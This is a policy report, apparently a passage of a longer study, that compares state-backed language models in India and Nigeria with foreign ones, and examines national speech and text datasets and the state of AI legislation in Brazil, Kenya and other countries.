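A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and has to teach it everything, from grammar to arithmetic, but gets to choose the training text, the tokenizer and the model's size.

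A developer adapting an open-weight model may first continue its next-token training on local text, as Sahabat-AI's makers did, and then fine-tune it on questions and answers. Awarri fine-tuned its model without this extra training.

The difference in computing is enormous. A common rule of thumb is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For Sarvam 105B, this gives 6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³. For N-ATLaS, it gives 6 × 8 billion × 0.39 billion, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, assuming Awarri went through its data once. Sarvam's main training run therefore took nearly 40,000 times as much computing as N-ATLaS's, which could perhaps have been done in a day on a single high-end chip.

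An adapted model inherits a lot from its base model. N-ATLaS has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the same size as Llama 3's, so Awarri almost certainly kept Meta's tokenizer. Fine-tuning may have improved the model's Yoruba, but it can't have reduced the number of tokens a Yoruba sentence needs. N-ATLaS also retained most of what Llama 3 had learned about Nigeria, right or wrong.

A model can also inherit licence terms from the model it is based on, and Awarri's terms are stricter than those it inherited. Sarvam released its models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use them commercially. Awarri and the Nigerian government require a separate commercial licence for N-ATLaS from any organisation with more than 1,000 active users a month. For Llama 3, the American model on which N-ATLaS is based, Meta requires a special licence only from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users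 when it was released. A Nigerian clinic network with 5,000 patients using the model each month would therefore need a separate licence for N-ATLaS but not for Llama 3.

### What the developers report

Sarvam AI's main evidence on Indian languages is a test it designed, now called IndiVibe. The company wrote 110 questions in English and translated them into 22 languages, each in both its native script and Latin letters. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct use of language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam reports that its 105B model won 90% of comparisons on average and its 30B model 89%.

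Testing Latin-letter text was a good idea, but a win rate doesn't show how much better the winning answers were. Questions first written in English are also a weak test of knowledge of India. On general tests, Sarvam reports results close to those of foreign models from 2025. For example, its 105B model scored 90.6% on a standard English exam, compared with 90.0% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

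Sarvam AI released an updated 105B model in November 2026. The company says it performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at a much lower price (Kanchwala, *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). Flash-Lite is one of Google's small, cheap models, so the comparison is sensible for a public service, but it doesn't show how Sarvam's model compares with the best foreign ones.

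Awarri Technologies had people rate N-ATLaS's answers out of 5. The averages were 4.21 in English, 3.98 in Hausa, 3.87 in Igbo and 2.69 in Yoruba. The Hausa ratings come from just 140 evaluations and, oddly, include a perfect 5.0 for usefulness but only 3.72 for accuracy. The bigger problem is that Awarri reports no scores for any other model, so readers can't tell whether N-ATLaS writes better Hausa than ChatGPT, or even than the Llama model it started from.

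### What other people's tests found

The broadest independent comparison comes from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, who tested ten open-weight models in October 2026 (before Sarvam's November update). The table shows some results for both Sarvam models, two versions of Google's Gemma 4, and Qwen3 30B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between rows.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | Sarvam 30B | Qwen3 30B |
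|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian exam questions | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| Facts about India, asked in Indian languages | 51.2 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 36.6 | 34.2 |
| Hard science questions in Indian languages | 72.5 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 59.7 | 58.5 |
| Following instructions in Indian languages | 82.9 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 45.5 | 66.7 |
| Translation from English (Indic Translation Bench) | 81.5 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
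| Translation from English (IN22, general text) | 47.1 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 36.9 |
| IndiVibe: usefulness | 83.0 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| IndiVibe: fluency | 80.1 | 80.3 | 74.4 | 60.6 | 31.9 |

Sarvam 105B is clearly a competent model, and on one translation test it beat all the others by a wide margin. On the other translation test, Gemma was slightly ahead. The two tests score differently: one asks a model to judge the translation, and the other counts how many short strings of letters it shares with a reference translation. (Sarvam 30B's score of 2.8 is so low that it may reflect answers in the wrong format.)

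Sarvam 105B also beat Gemma on three of the four measures in IndiVibe, Sarvam's own test. But in two other tests of open-ended answers, which NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran with the same judge model, Gemma 4 31B led on language quality, by 3.96 to 3.34 and by 4.92 to 3.64. A minister could therefore find a test to support or dispute the claim that Sarvam writes the best Hindi.

Gemma scored higher than Sarvam on both tests of knowledge about India, a subject on which a home-built model should be strong. A lack of computing per answer doesn't explain Sarvam's lower scores, because the 26-billion-parameter Gemma scored higher on both tests with about 4 billion active parameters, fewer than half as many as Sarvam 105B uses.

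The gap was larger for the smaller Sarvam model, Sarvam 30B. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested it and Gemma 4 31B on 3,471 questions from Indian textbooks, exam guides and reference books, covering subjects such as law, history and folk culture. In English, Gemma answered 62% correctly and Sarvam 49%. In Hindi, Gemma rose to 67% and Sarvam fell to 39%. Gemma was ahead in all nine Indian languages tested.

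That comparison puts Sarvam 30B at a disadvantage, because it uses about 2.4 billion parameters per token while Gemma uses all 31 billion. The judge was also an older Gemma model, which might be biased towards other Gemma models, although simple word-matching ranked the models in the same order in English. The drop from English to Hindi is harder to discount, because a model made for India should arguably do at least as well in Hindi.

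Foreign models also did better on two narrower tests. *VakyArth* (2026) tests whether models understand what people imply in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Gemma 4 31B chose the right meaning 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Sarvam 105B, and its translations were better.

*IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn an ordinary question into a database query. A chatbot would need to do this if an official asked in Hindi how many ration cards a district had issued. Sarvam 105B succeeded in 20% of cases in English and an average of 13% in five Indian languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in 54% and 48%. Switching from English lowered both models' scores by six or seven percentage points, which was about a third of Sarvam's successes and a tenth of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

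Sarvam's models also trail on general ability. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points on its overall index, while other open-weight models of about the same total size scored between 22 and 33. Sarvam 105B did relatively well on tasks that require planning and using software tools, outscoring two of those models.

Outsiders know less about what Param2 can do, which is a pity because its developer, BharatGen, received far more public money than Sarvam. *IndicParam*, the test of smaller Indian languages, covers both Param2 and Sarvam 30B, but *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* notes that some of *IndicParam*'s authors have links to BharatGen.

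#### Speech

The results for speech recognition are more encouraging. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash with three Indian-built systems. The table gives word error rates, so lower is better.

| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Sarvam Saaras v3 | IndicConformer | SraVaani 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
| Bengali | 24.7% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 19.8% |
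| Kannada | 32.9% | 31.2% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| Assamese | 23.2% | 19.1% | 18.5% | 19.4% |
| Konkani | 80.9% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 54.7% |

Indian and foreign systems perform almost equally in Hindi, but the Indian ones do clearly better in Assamese and Konkani. The Konkani result rests on only 11 minutes of audio, and a system that gets more than half the words wrong is still useless for a telephone helpline. SraVaani's developers also ran the comparison themselves. The pattern is still plausible, because recordings of Konkani are scarce and a team that collects some can overtake a much richer company.

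#### Evidence from other countries

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how well home-built models answer questions about their own countries, but it covers none of the five countries in this report. It tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian, using 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Fifteen native speakers also rated longer answers.

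OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88% on the Korean questions, while HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 72%. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o scored 73% and the Thai model Typhoon scored 46%. The local model did better only on the Chinese questions, where Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 85% and GPT-4o scored 82%.

All the models in the study, including GPT-4o, are now old, so we can infer little from these numbers about current models. Typhoon was also small, so its loss to GPT-4o is unsurprising. A more useful comparison is with Llama 3 8B, the American model that Typhoon's developers adapted. Llama scored 47% on the Thai questions, about the same as Typhoon, but the Thai raters gave Llama 1.0 out of 5 for fluency and Typhoon 3.0. The adaptation apparently improved the model's written Thai without adding much to its knowledge of Thailand. That should worry Awarri, which used the same base model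 and had a similar aim.

### Political answers, bias and safety

A government that pays for a model might influence which topics the model refuses to discuss. There is little good evidence on whether any of the five governments has done so.

In January 2025 The Telegraph Online, an Indian news site, asked Krutrim, a privately built Indian chatbot, political questions. Krutrim gave the same refusal to a question about why India had slipped in a press-freedom ranking under Narendra Modi and to one about criminal charges that the home minister had been cleared of. Later that year, according to DW, an Indian user asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok whether Modi or the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi was more honest, and Grok answered Gandhi.

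This evidence is too thin to show that Indian models are more timid than foreign ones. Krutrim is not state-backed, the sample is only a handful of questions, and Grok is unusually willing to take sides. Still, an Indian company certainly has more to fear from an Indian minister than Musk does. Someone should put the same few hundred political questions to Sarvam, Param2, ChatGPT and Gemini, in several languages, and publish every answer. This would take a few days and cost very little.

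Foreign models also have political biases. DeepSeek's models are known for avoiding questions about the Tiananmen Square killings, and Indian users soon asked them about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Adapting an open-weight model can change this behaviour. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions that the original had avoided. A ministry could do the same, but it would first need to identify the answers it wanted to change.

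An early Sarvam model showed more caste bias than some foreign models, even though local developers are more likely to recognise caste stereotypes. Without examples to guide it, the model scored 0.43 for stereotyping on the caste questions in *BharatBBQ* (2025), the bias test that India's IT ministry also uses. Google's Gemma (0.19) and Microsoft's Phi (0.27) did better, while Meta's Llama (0.51) did worse. Sarvam has since replaced that model. It says it trained the new ones on safety examples that include risks specific to India, following an internal document on how they should behave. Publishing that document would help users see what the company means by safe.

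Chae and colleagues found that models adapted for a single language or country were generally easier to trick into giving harmful answers than leading general-purpose models.

For most users, a confident wrong answer is probably a more common danger. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge by adding points for right answers, subtracting them for wrong ones and giving zero when a model declines to answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72, because both usually guessed when they lacked the answer. Someone asking about a drug dose would be better off with a model that declined to answer than with one that guessed. Sarvam has since updated the 105B model, so its score may have improved.

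### Who uses these models?

In February 2026 Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models* reported that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India. Indus is Sarvam's rival app, and public figures for it are harder to find. Suppose, generously, that it had a million weekly users and that its answers were five percentage points more accurate than ChatGPT's. Averaged over the users of both, accuracy would rise by:

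5 × 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.05 percentage points

State-backed models can also reach people through existing services. Sarvam 30B runs the company's voice agents, which businesses use to talk to customers, and callers don't choose which model answers. In 2025 the authority behind Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, announced a deal with Sarvam for voice services in several Indian languages. Contracts like this could give a state-backed model tens of millions of users even if nobody gives up ChatGPT. In Indonesia, GoTo has offered Sahabat-AI through its GoPay payment app, though people with access to the feature may not use it.

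The figures for N-ATLaS are much worse. Its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, showed 259 downloads in a month, and none of the hosting companies that work with the site offered to run it. One download can serve many people, but the licence limits each service to 1,000 users. If every download that month had become a separate service and reached that limit, N-ATLaS would have served 259,000 people, or about 0.1% of Nigerians. The real number is surely far lower, and the government could raise it at no cost by removing the cap.

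Sarvam itself now sells access to foreign models through Token Factory, a service it launched on 16 November 2026 to run models on machines in India for other companies. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, reports that six of the eight models offered were Chinese, including models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and only one was Sarvam's own. The decision dismayed many Indians. Bordoloi defends it as a way for a start-up to earn money while it does harder research, but accepts the critics' point that public money has helped a company that now mostly offers Chinese models.

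The list of models doesn't show which ones customers choose, and they may still mostly choose Sarvam's own. But Sarvam evidently expects Indian businesses to want other models besides Sarvam 105B.

### Should a government build a model or adapt one?

The day after that launch, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that dependence on foreign models could make India a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He wants India to have its own technology, with an emphasis on Indian languages and voice. Sarvam also plans to build a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and charge a fifth of what global rivals do, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

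Bordoloi disagrees. He argues that India built a huge services industry on top of the computer and the internet without reinventing either. He thinks it should do the same with AI, because the race to build the largest models is expensive, crowded and too fast for a newcomer.

Adapting an existing model is cheaper than training one from scratch, by a wider margin than N-ATLaS would suggest. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat continued training a partly trained NVIDIA model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. Sarvam trained its 105B model on more than 100 times as much text.

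| Test in Indian languages | Before | After, with public data only | After, with new translated data | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian exam questions | 44.4 | 63.2 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| School maths problems | 40.4 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 61.9 |

Data that anyone can download produced most of the gain. Some of the gain would have come anyway, since the model had not finished its original training. NVIDIA could also fill the other 55 billion tokens with its own original training mix, which helps a model keep its existing skills. A ministry adapting someone else's model might not have that mix. In a related experiment, half of the English scores fell slightly. Still, this looks like a much better approach for Nigeria than fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model that was already 17 months old when N-ATLaS came out.

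However, building a model can reduce running costs. Sarvam designed its tokenizer for all 22 official Indian languages, including Odia and Santali, which need many tokens on OpenAI's models. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists an introductory price of 25 rupees per million output tokens, less than 30 US cents. But the model officially supports only English and the ten most-spoken Indian languages, so it may barely handle Santali even though its tokenizer encodes the language efficiently.

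**Skills** are a better reason to build. In 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, adapted from an open-weight model by the French company Mistral. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes that work as the first in a series of technical explorations. Sarvam-M scored 8 on the Artificial Analysis index, and within a year the company had trained a model from scratch that scored 18. India now has engineers who have run a large training project from start to finish, and they couldn't have learned all of that by fine-tuning. This is an industrial policy benefit, and it helps a farmer in Bihar only if those engineers go on to build something the farmer uses.

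Developers can both adapt existing models and build their own. Sarvam gained experience by adapting someone else's model before it trained its own, and that order seems sensible for Kenya or Nigeria too.

**Bargaining power** is harder to judge. In theory, foreign companies offer better terms to a country that has an alternative. But OpenAI and Google were already giving many Indians a year or more of their paid plans free in late 2025, before Sarvam had released either of its large models. They were presumably more concerned about competing with each other than with Sarvam. Open-weight models also provide bargaining power, because a ministry that can run Gemma or Qwen on its own machines doesn't have to accept OpenAI's price.

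On **security**, Raghavan is right about closed models, which their owners can withdraw or change at any time. A downloaded open-weight model keeps working whatever its developer does. Running a Chinese model in India also keeps users' questions away from the Chinese developer, so some of the alarm about Token Factory is misplaced. The remaining risks are that a model contains biases or deliberate flaws that nobody has found, and that foreign developers stop releasing new versions. A home-built model protects against these, although Sarvam's models still depend on American chips.

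That protection could be worth buying if it is cheap. The government supported Sarvam's training with 99 crore rupees, about 1% of what it announced for the IndiaAI Mission. Matching the world's best models would cost far more, and a country doesn't need to match them to get this protection.

Neglected languages should be the strongest argument for building models at home, since foreign companies have little commercial reason to improve their models in languages such as Konkani. But Sarvam's chat models support the Indian languages with the most speakers, which foreign models already handle well. The three Nigerian languages in N-ATLaS are likewise the country's largest. Param2 fits the argument better because it covers all 22 of India's official languages, so independent tests of its Bodo and Santali would be more useful than another comparison in Hindi.

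For text, governments should usually adapt the best recent open-weight model, using much more local data than Awarri did, and release the result without a cap on users. Building their own models makes more sense for speech recognition, where data are scarcer, models are cheaper and local teams are already ahead. India can also afford to train large text models, but it should ask each developer to show that the new model does something for Indians that an adapted Gemma can't.

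## Do national datasets and partnerships change foreign models?

Public datasets can greatly improve foreign models, particularly at recognising speech. But the best-documented gains come from recordings that Google, Meta and foundations paid for, and are mostly in open-weight models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. India's government has also paid for a lot of useful data. It is hard to show that this data has changed ChatGPT or Gemini, because their developers disclose little about their training data.

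### From a recording to a model

Bhashini, the Indian government's translation programme, pays universities and institutes to collect data. It has reportedly given $5–6 million to AI4Bharat, the research lab in Chennai, and funded more than 70 institutes, according to Inc42's *IIT-Madras’ AI4Bharat Unveils IndicVoices, Offers Access To 7,300 Hours Of Speech Datasets*. AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* (2025) describes one result, a collection of 7,348 hours of unscripted speech from 16,237 people in 22 languages. The collection has since grown to about 23,700 hours.

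AI4Bharat also builds translation data in two ways (Kunchukuttan, 2026, *AI4Bharat*). Software uses an embedding model to match sentences in different languages that are close in meaning, which has produced 232 million pairs in 12 languages. Human translators wrote another 800,000 pairs in 22 languages, and their work is the only source of pairs for the smallest languages.

Raw recordings need a lot of cleaning. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this process. It describes Project Vaani, a similar effort by the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru and its technology park, ARTPARK. Speakers looked at pictures and said whatever came to mind, which works for people who can't read and for languages without a script. Software flagged files with noise, long silences or inconsistent details about the speaker. People from the same district then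 checked samples and wrote the transcripts.

Bhashini's *Data Sharing Policy* sets a licence that lets anyone use the data, including commercially, if they give credit. It also allows Bhashini to withhold data from outsiders for up to six months, to give Indian start-ups and researchers a head start. The stated aim is to help public projects compete with companies that hold far more data. This is partly an industrial policy, and better foreign models would be a side effect.

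The evidence here is limited, but the duty to give credit probably doesn't force a company to disclose its training data. The duty applies when someone shares the data, and a company can train on a recording without republishing it.

| Step | Public evidence for Bhashini and AI4Bharat data |
|---|---|
| Collection and cleaning | Good: counts of hours, speakers and languages, and published methods |
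| Licence and release | Good: an open licence and free downloads |
| Use in Indian models | Good: several developers name the datasets |
| Use in foreign models | Patchy: a few developers name them, but most don't list their sources |
| Measured gain in foreign models | Some for open-weight models, very little for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude |

Indian developers use the data. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) lists Sangraha, AI4Bharat's large collection of text, among the sources for an early BharatGen model. *SraVaani 1.0* reports speech recognition for 65 Indian languages and dialects, trained entirely on public datasets. Disclosure is incomplete even in India. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* notes that several developers report large Indian-language collections that nobody else can download.

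Some foreign developers name the sources of their training data. The Canadian company Cohere fine-tuned its Aya 101 model in 2024 on a collection that included Indian-language tasks from AI4Bharat, but it did not isolate the effect of those tasks on the model.

Gains have been measured only in models that anyone can retrain. In 2023 AI4Bharat fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight speech model, Whisper, on 10,700 hours of Indian speech. The fine-tuned model had the lowest error rate on 39 of 59 tests, although AI4Bharat assembled both the training data and the tests. More recently, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat adapted an NVIDIA model, and public data produced most of the gain. These results show that the data can improve a foreign model, but not that OpenAI or Google has used it in a product that Indians use.

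### Who paid?

Project Vaani's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India* states that Google funds Vaani. Google also leads WAXAL, a collection of speech in 27 African languages. Google says in *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* that it released Vaani's recordings through Bhashini, the Indian government's platform, so the government did not necessarily buy every dataset on the platform.

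Even AI4Bharat has mixed funding. It lists grants from Bhashini, money from two Indian philanthropies, and computing credits and research grants from Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. IISc took money from FAIR Forward, a German government initiative, for recordings in nine languages that would also support India's national language mission.

Groups in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria lead African Next Voices, with support from the Gates Foundation and Meta. The Nigerian partner is Data Science Nigeria, whose head wrote the preface to the Nigerian government's review of its AI strategy. A reader of that review could easily credit the government with work that the Gates Foundation and Meta funded.

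Researchers started two other well-known projects themselves. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has built datasets in languages such as Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili and Luo since 2019, at first mostly with volunteers. Sahasranamam, in *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI*, credits it with ensuring that models reflect local ways of knowing, but offers no test results. For Indonesia, NusaCrowd's volunteers found more than 100 existing datasets, many of them hard to obtain, and put them into a common format. Other researchers then used the collection to fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 for Indonesian languages.

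| Dataset or project | Main support | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| IndicVoices | Indian government, through Bhashini | 22 Indian |
| Vaani | Google | 105 Indian |
| WAXAL | Google | 27 African |
| African Next Voices | Gates Foundation and Meta | Up to 20 African (planned) |
| Masakhane's datasets | Volunteers, later also grants | Dozens of African |
| NusaCrowd | Mostly volunteers | Indonesian and regional languages |

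These language counts make the datasets look more comprehensive than they are. Vaani has about 480 hours of Chakma but only about two hours of Bhili, which has about 10 million speakers. Still, no government programme in the five countries covers as many languages as Vaani.

### How much does the data help?

In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on recordings in 19 African languages, making a separate version for each language. They tested these versions on new speakers from WAXAL and on FLEURS, an independent set of sentences read aloud. The table gives average word error rates, which can exceed 100% if a model adds enough words.

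| Model | WAXAL: before | WAXAL: after | FLEURS, six languages: before | FLEURS, six languages: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 3n | 98% | 43% | 84% | 62% |
| OpenAI's Whisper | 123% | 51% | 105% | 59% |
| Meta's MMS | 51% (17 languages) | 42% | 36% | 42% |

Gemma and Whisper improved greatly, from useless to poor. MMS got worse on FLEURS, where it had started with an advantage because Meta originally trained it on that dataset. The gains also varied by language. Whisper remained useless for Malagasy, mostly repeating the same word.

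The WAXAL dataset would do less for speech recognition in Nigeria and Kenya than its list of languages suggests. Its Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Swahili, Kikuyu and Luo recordings are studio readings by a few voice actors, made for text-to-speech software. It does include transcribed everyday speech in Fula (Fulfulde), one of the languages missing from Nigeria's own model.

Pulikodan and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on Vaani improved Gemma 3n and Whisper in both large and small languages. They also fine-tuned Whisper on Hindi from one state at a time, and each version tended to do better in nearby states than in distant ones. Collecting data by district, as Vaani does, therefore seems worth the effort.

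The strongest evidence comes from Meta, because it trained versions of a speech model with and without the recordings it had commissioned or had supported through Mozilla's Common Voice project. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which covers more than 1,600 languages. The results below are character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words.

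| Languages | Without the new recordings | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 13 languages already in Meta's other data | 39.5% | 11.5% |
| Languages new to the model | 47.0% | 22.6% |

General progress can't explain this gap, since the two versions differed only in their data. The test clips came from the same collections as the new training data, so some of the gap may come from familiarity with the recording conditions. The experiment tested data that Meta helped pay for, so it shows what a government's recordings could do if a company used them, but not that any company has done so.

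Meta's training data also included African Next Voices and a small set of recordings that Meta supported in 11 African languages, including Kanuri. If the Kanuri-speaking farmer in Borno gets a usable voice service, those recordings may have contributed more to it than Nigeria's strategy did.

Keren and colleagues also fine-tuned their smallest model on 6.5 hours of Nigerian Fulfulde speech, which cut its character error rate in that language from 23.7% to 16.4%. Their largest model's error rate was 26.8%. Such training takes about an hour on 32 chips for a model of this size, so a ministry with a small budget could record a few hours of a neglected language and fine-tune a model itself, without waiting for a foreign company to do so.

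### What do the companies do for these markets?

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test the company built for India, with 2,278 questions on Indian culture and daily life. A group of 261 local experts wrote the questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), and set marking criteria for each answer. Writing the questions directly in each language avoids the main weakness of translated exams, but a test changes a model only if the developer acts on the results.

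OpenAI reports large improvements on IndQA over time, but these are exaggerated because it kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. Suppose an old model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and a new one can answer those and 100 more. The gain is 10 percentage points on all the questions, but 25 points on the 400 that the old model failed. OpenAI warns that the selection may put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models, and that scores in different languages aren't comparable.

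Google comes closest to linking a public dataset to a product. In *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026), it announces that its voice assistant, Gemini Live, can now converse in more than 25 Indian languages and dialects. Google describes its language work as "building on" collaborations such as Vaani, but it doesn't say whether it trained Gemini on Vaani's recordings, and it gives no error rates.

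The clearest example of a government partnership changing a model also comes from India. AI Kosh's *Large-Scale Multilingual Training Datasets for Large Language Models* describes 12 billion tokens of software-generated text in 10 Indian languages, released with Meta and Sarvam, and a version of Meta's Llama 4 fine-tuned on some of it. AI Kosh promises "measurable improvements" but gives no measurements. It showed 23 downloads of the model and between 3 and 17 of each dataset listed. The fine-tuned model is a separate copy, so it does not change the assistant that Meta runs in WhatsApp.

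Most other announcements leave the model alone:

| Activity | What it provides | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live's new languages | Spoken conversation in more Indian languages | Probably, but Google gives no scores |
| Llama 4 on the government's platform | A fine-tuned copy to download | Yes, for the few who use it |
| IndQA | A way to measure answers | Only if OpenAI trains differently as a result |
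| HealthVaani | A Gemini-based assistant for community health workers | No, it adds documents and an app around Gemini |
| Gemini in Indian data centres | Processing inside the country | No |
| Google's AI course | 56 hours of free training | No |

Google's *Powering India's AI Progress* describes HealthVaani, a pilot to which Google gave $2.5 million and in which two Indian ministries are partners. The pilot may still do more for patients than a retrained model would, but a free course or a new office in Delhi is not evidence that a model's Hindi has improved. Most deals in the other countries also build skills and capacity, including Microsoft's courses in Nigeria and the planned computing centre with Huawei and iFlytek in Rio de Janeiro.

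### Would the gains have come anyway?

OpenAI says it started with India because the country has about a billion people who don't mainly use English and is ChatGPT's second-largest market. A company with that many customers there would want its models to handle Hindi well even if Bhashini didn't exist. Models have also improved at nearly everything, so some progress in Indian languages would have come without any special effort.

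Anthropic's exam scores fit this explanation. The table shows how far scores in each language trailed those in English for Anthropic's large models from 2025 and 2026. India had run Bhashini since 2022, while Kenya and Nigeria had no government programme of that size.

| Language | Gap in 2025 | Gap in 2026 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.2% | 0.6% | 81% |
| Bengali | 4.3% | 0.8% | 81% |
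| Swahili | 10.2% | 0.8% | 92% |
| Yoruba | 19.7% | 1.5% | 92% |

Languages without a programme like Bhashini caught up at least as fast. This is weak evidence against Bhashini, since its data may have helped before 2025 and a written exam doesn't measure what speech recordings contributed. But it does mean that one can infer little about Bhashini's effect from a rise in Hindi scores alone.

However, general progress doesn't reach every language equally. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that TinyAya, a small model from Cohere, did much better in the languages with the most data, even though Cohere designed it to be multilingual.

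Publishing data isn't enough either. IndicVoices includes Konkani, yet Google's Gemini 3 Flash did far worse in Konkani than AI4Bharat's own system in the small *SraVaani 1.0* test. Google either didn't use the public recordings or didn't use them well.

Bhojpuri and Maithili are a more natural comparison because they are related languages of northern India. Maithili is on the official list that IndicVoices follows, and Bhojpuri isn't. Gemini Live now supports both, so official status was evidently not necessary. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of market size, because Google's own Vaani project has over 450 hours of speech in each language. Because both programmes run in the same places, it is very hard to tell which one helped.

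Bhashini could settle much of this by planning the comparison in advance. It can't record every language at once, so it could pair neglected languages that have similar numbers of speakers, amounts of online text and starting error rates. It would then choose at random which language in each pair to record and release first. Testers would keep a few hours of unpublished recordings in each language and run the main foreign models on them every few months. If the models improved faster on the released languages across many pairs, the dataset programme would be the likely cause. Models that finished training before the release should show no such difference, so testing them would help check that the pairs were well matched.

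The test would need at least a year or two, because companies take time to train new models. In the meantime, Google or Meta might start collecting data in one of the unreleased languages. A quicker option is to copy Meta's experiment. When a foreign company next wants a partnership with an Indian ministry, the ministry could ask it to train two small models, one with the public data and one without, and publish both scores.

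## Can these governments change a model by law?

Governments can change foreign AI models by law, but so far they have mostly used it to restrict the models. Authorities in Brazil, India and Indonesia have interrupted a company's AI training, pushed chatbots to refuse requests and blocked one chatbot. Most of these changes were partial or brief. The authorities relied on laws about personal data, internet platforms and elections, because none of the five countries appears to have passed a general AI law.

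The national strategies gave nobody the power to change a model by law, because a foreign company can ignore a strategy. A statute is a law that the legislature passes and courts enforce. A regulator's order applies an existing law to a particular company, usually with a deadline and a penalty. Orders are fast, but a regulator can issue one only if a law already allows it. Guidelines and advisories usually aren't binding, although a company may follow them to avoid stricter measures.

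### Where the laws stand

| Country | Main instruments | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | The Senate passed it in December 2024; still in the Chamber of Deputies on 1 October 2026 |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | First reading in April 2026; still awaiting its second in August |
| Nigeria | Two bills, on the digital economy and on digital sovereignty | Neither was law in mid-2026 |
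| India | Governance guidelines (November 2025); rules on synthetic content (February 2026) | The guidelines are voluntary; the rules are in force |
| Indonesia | Two draft presidential regulations; a proposed AI law | Regulations apparently unsigned in mid-November 2026; a parliamentary committee wants the law on the 2027 programme |

Brazil came closest to passing a statute. The president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, agreed a timetable that would have brought its AI bill to a vote on 27 May 2026, but the vote never happened. The law firm TozziniFreire's briefing *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive clauses and the October elections. By the start of October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China,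 regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Brazilian regulators have written rules for their own sectors. Since August 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine has prohibited AI systems from giving a diagnosis or treatment decision directly to a patient. The council regulates doctors, so its rule probably doesn't stop ChatGPT from answering someone who has no doctor, but it might well stop a clinic from offering that person a safer tool.

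Kenya's bill comes from one senator, Karen Nyamu. CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem* recounts that an earlier attempt, the Robotics and AI Society Bill, failed. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, listed no vote on the new bill by 10 August.

The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes an AI commissioner with powers to inspect systems, demand information and impose fines. Anyone using AI in areas such as healthcare, farming or public administration would first have to assess the risks to human rights. They would also have to keep records of training data for at least five years, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The largest fine on conviction is five million shillings, or about $39,000, which is small for a company like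 Google. But the bill also allows two years in prison, and directors who knew of an offence and did too little to prevent it would also be guilty.

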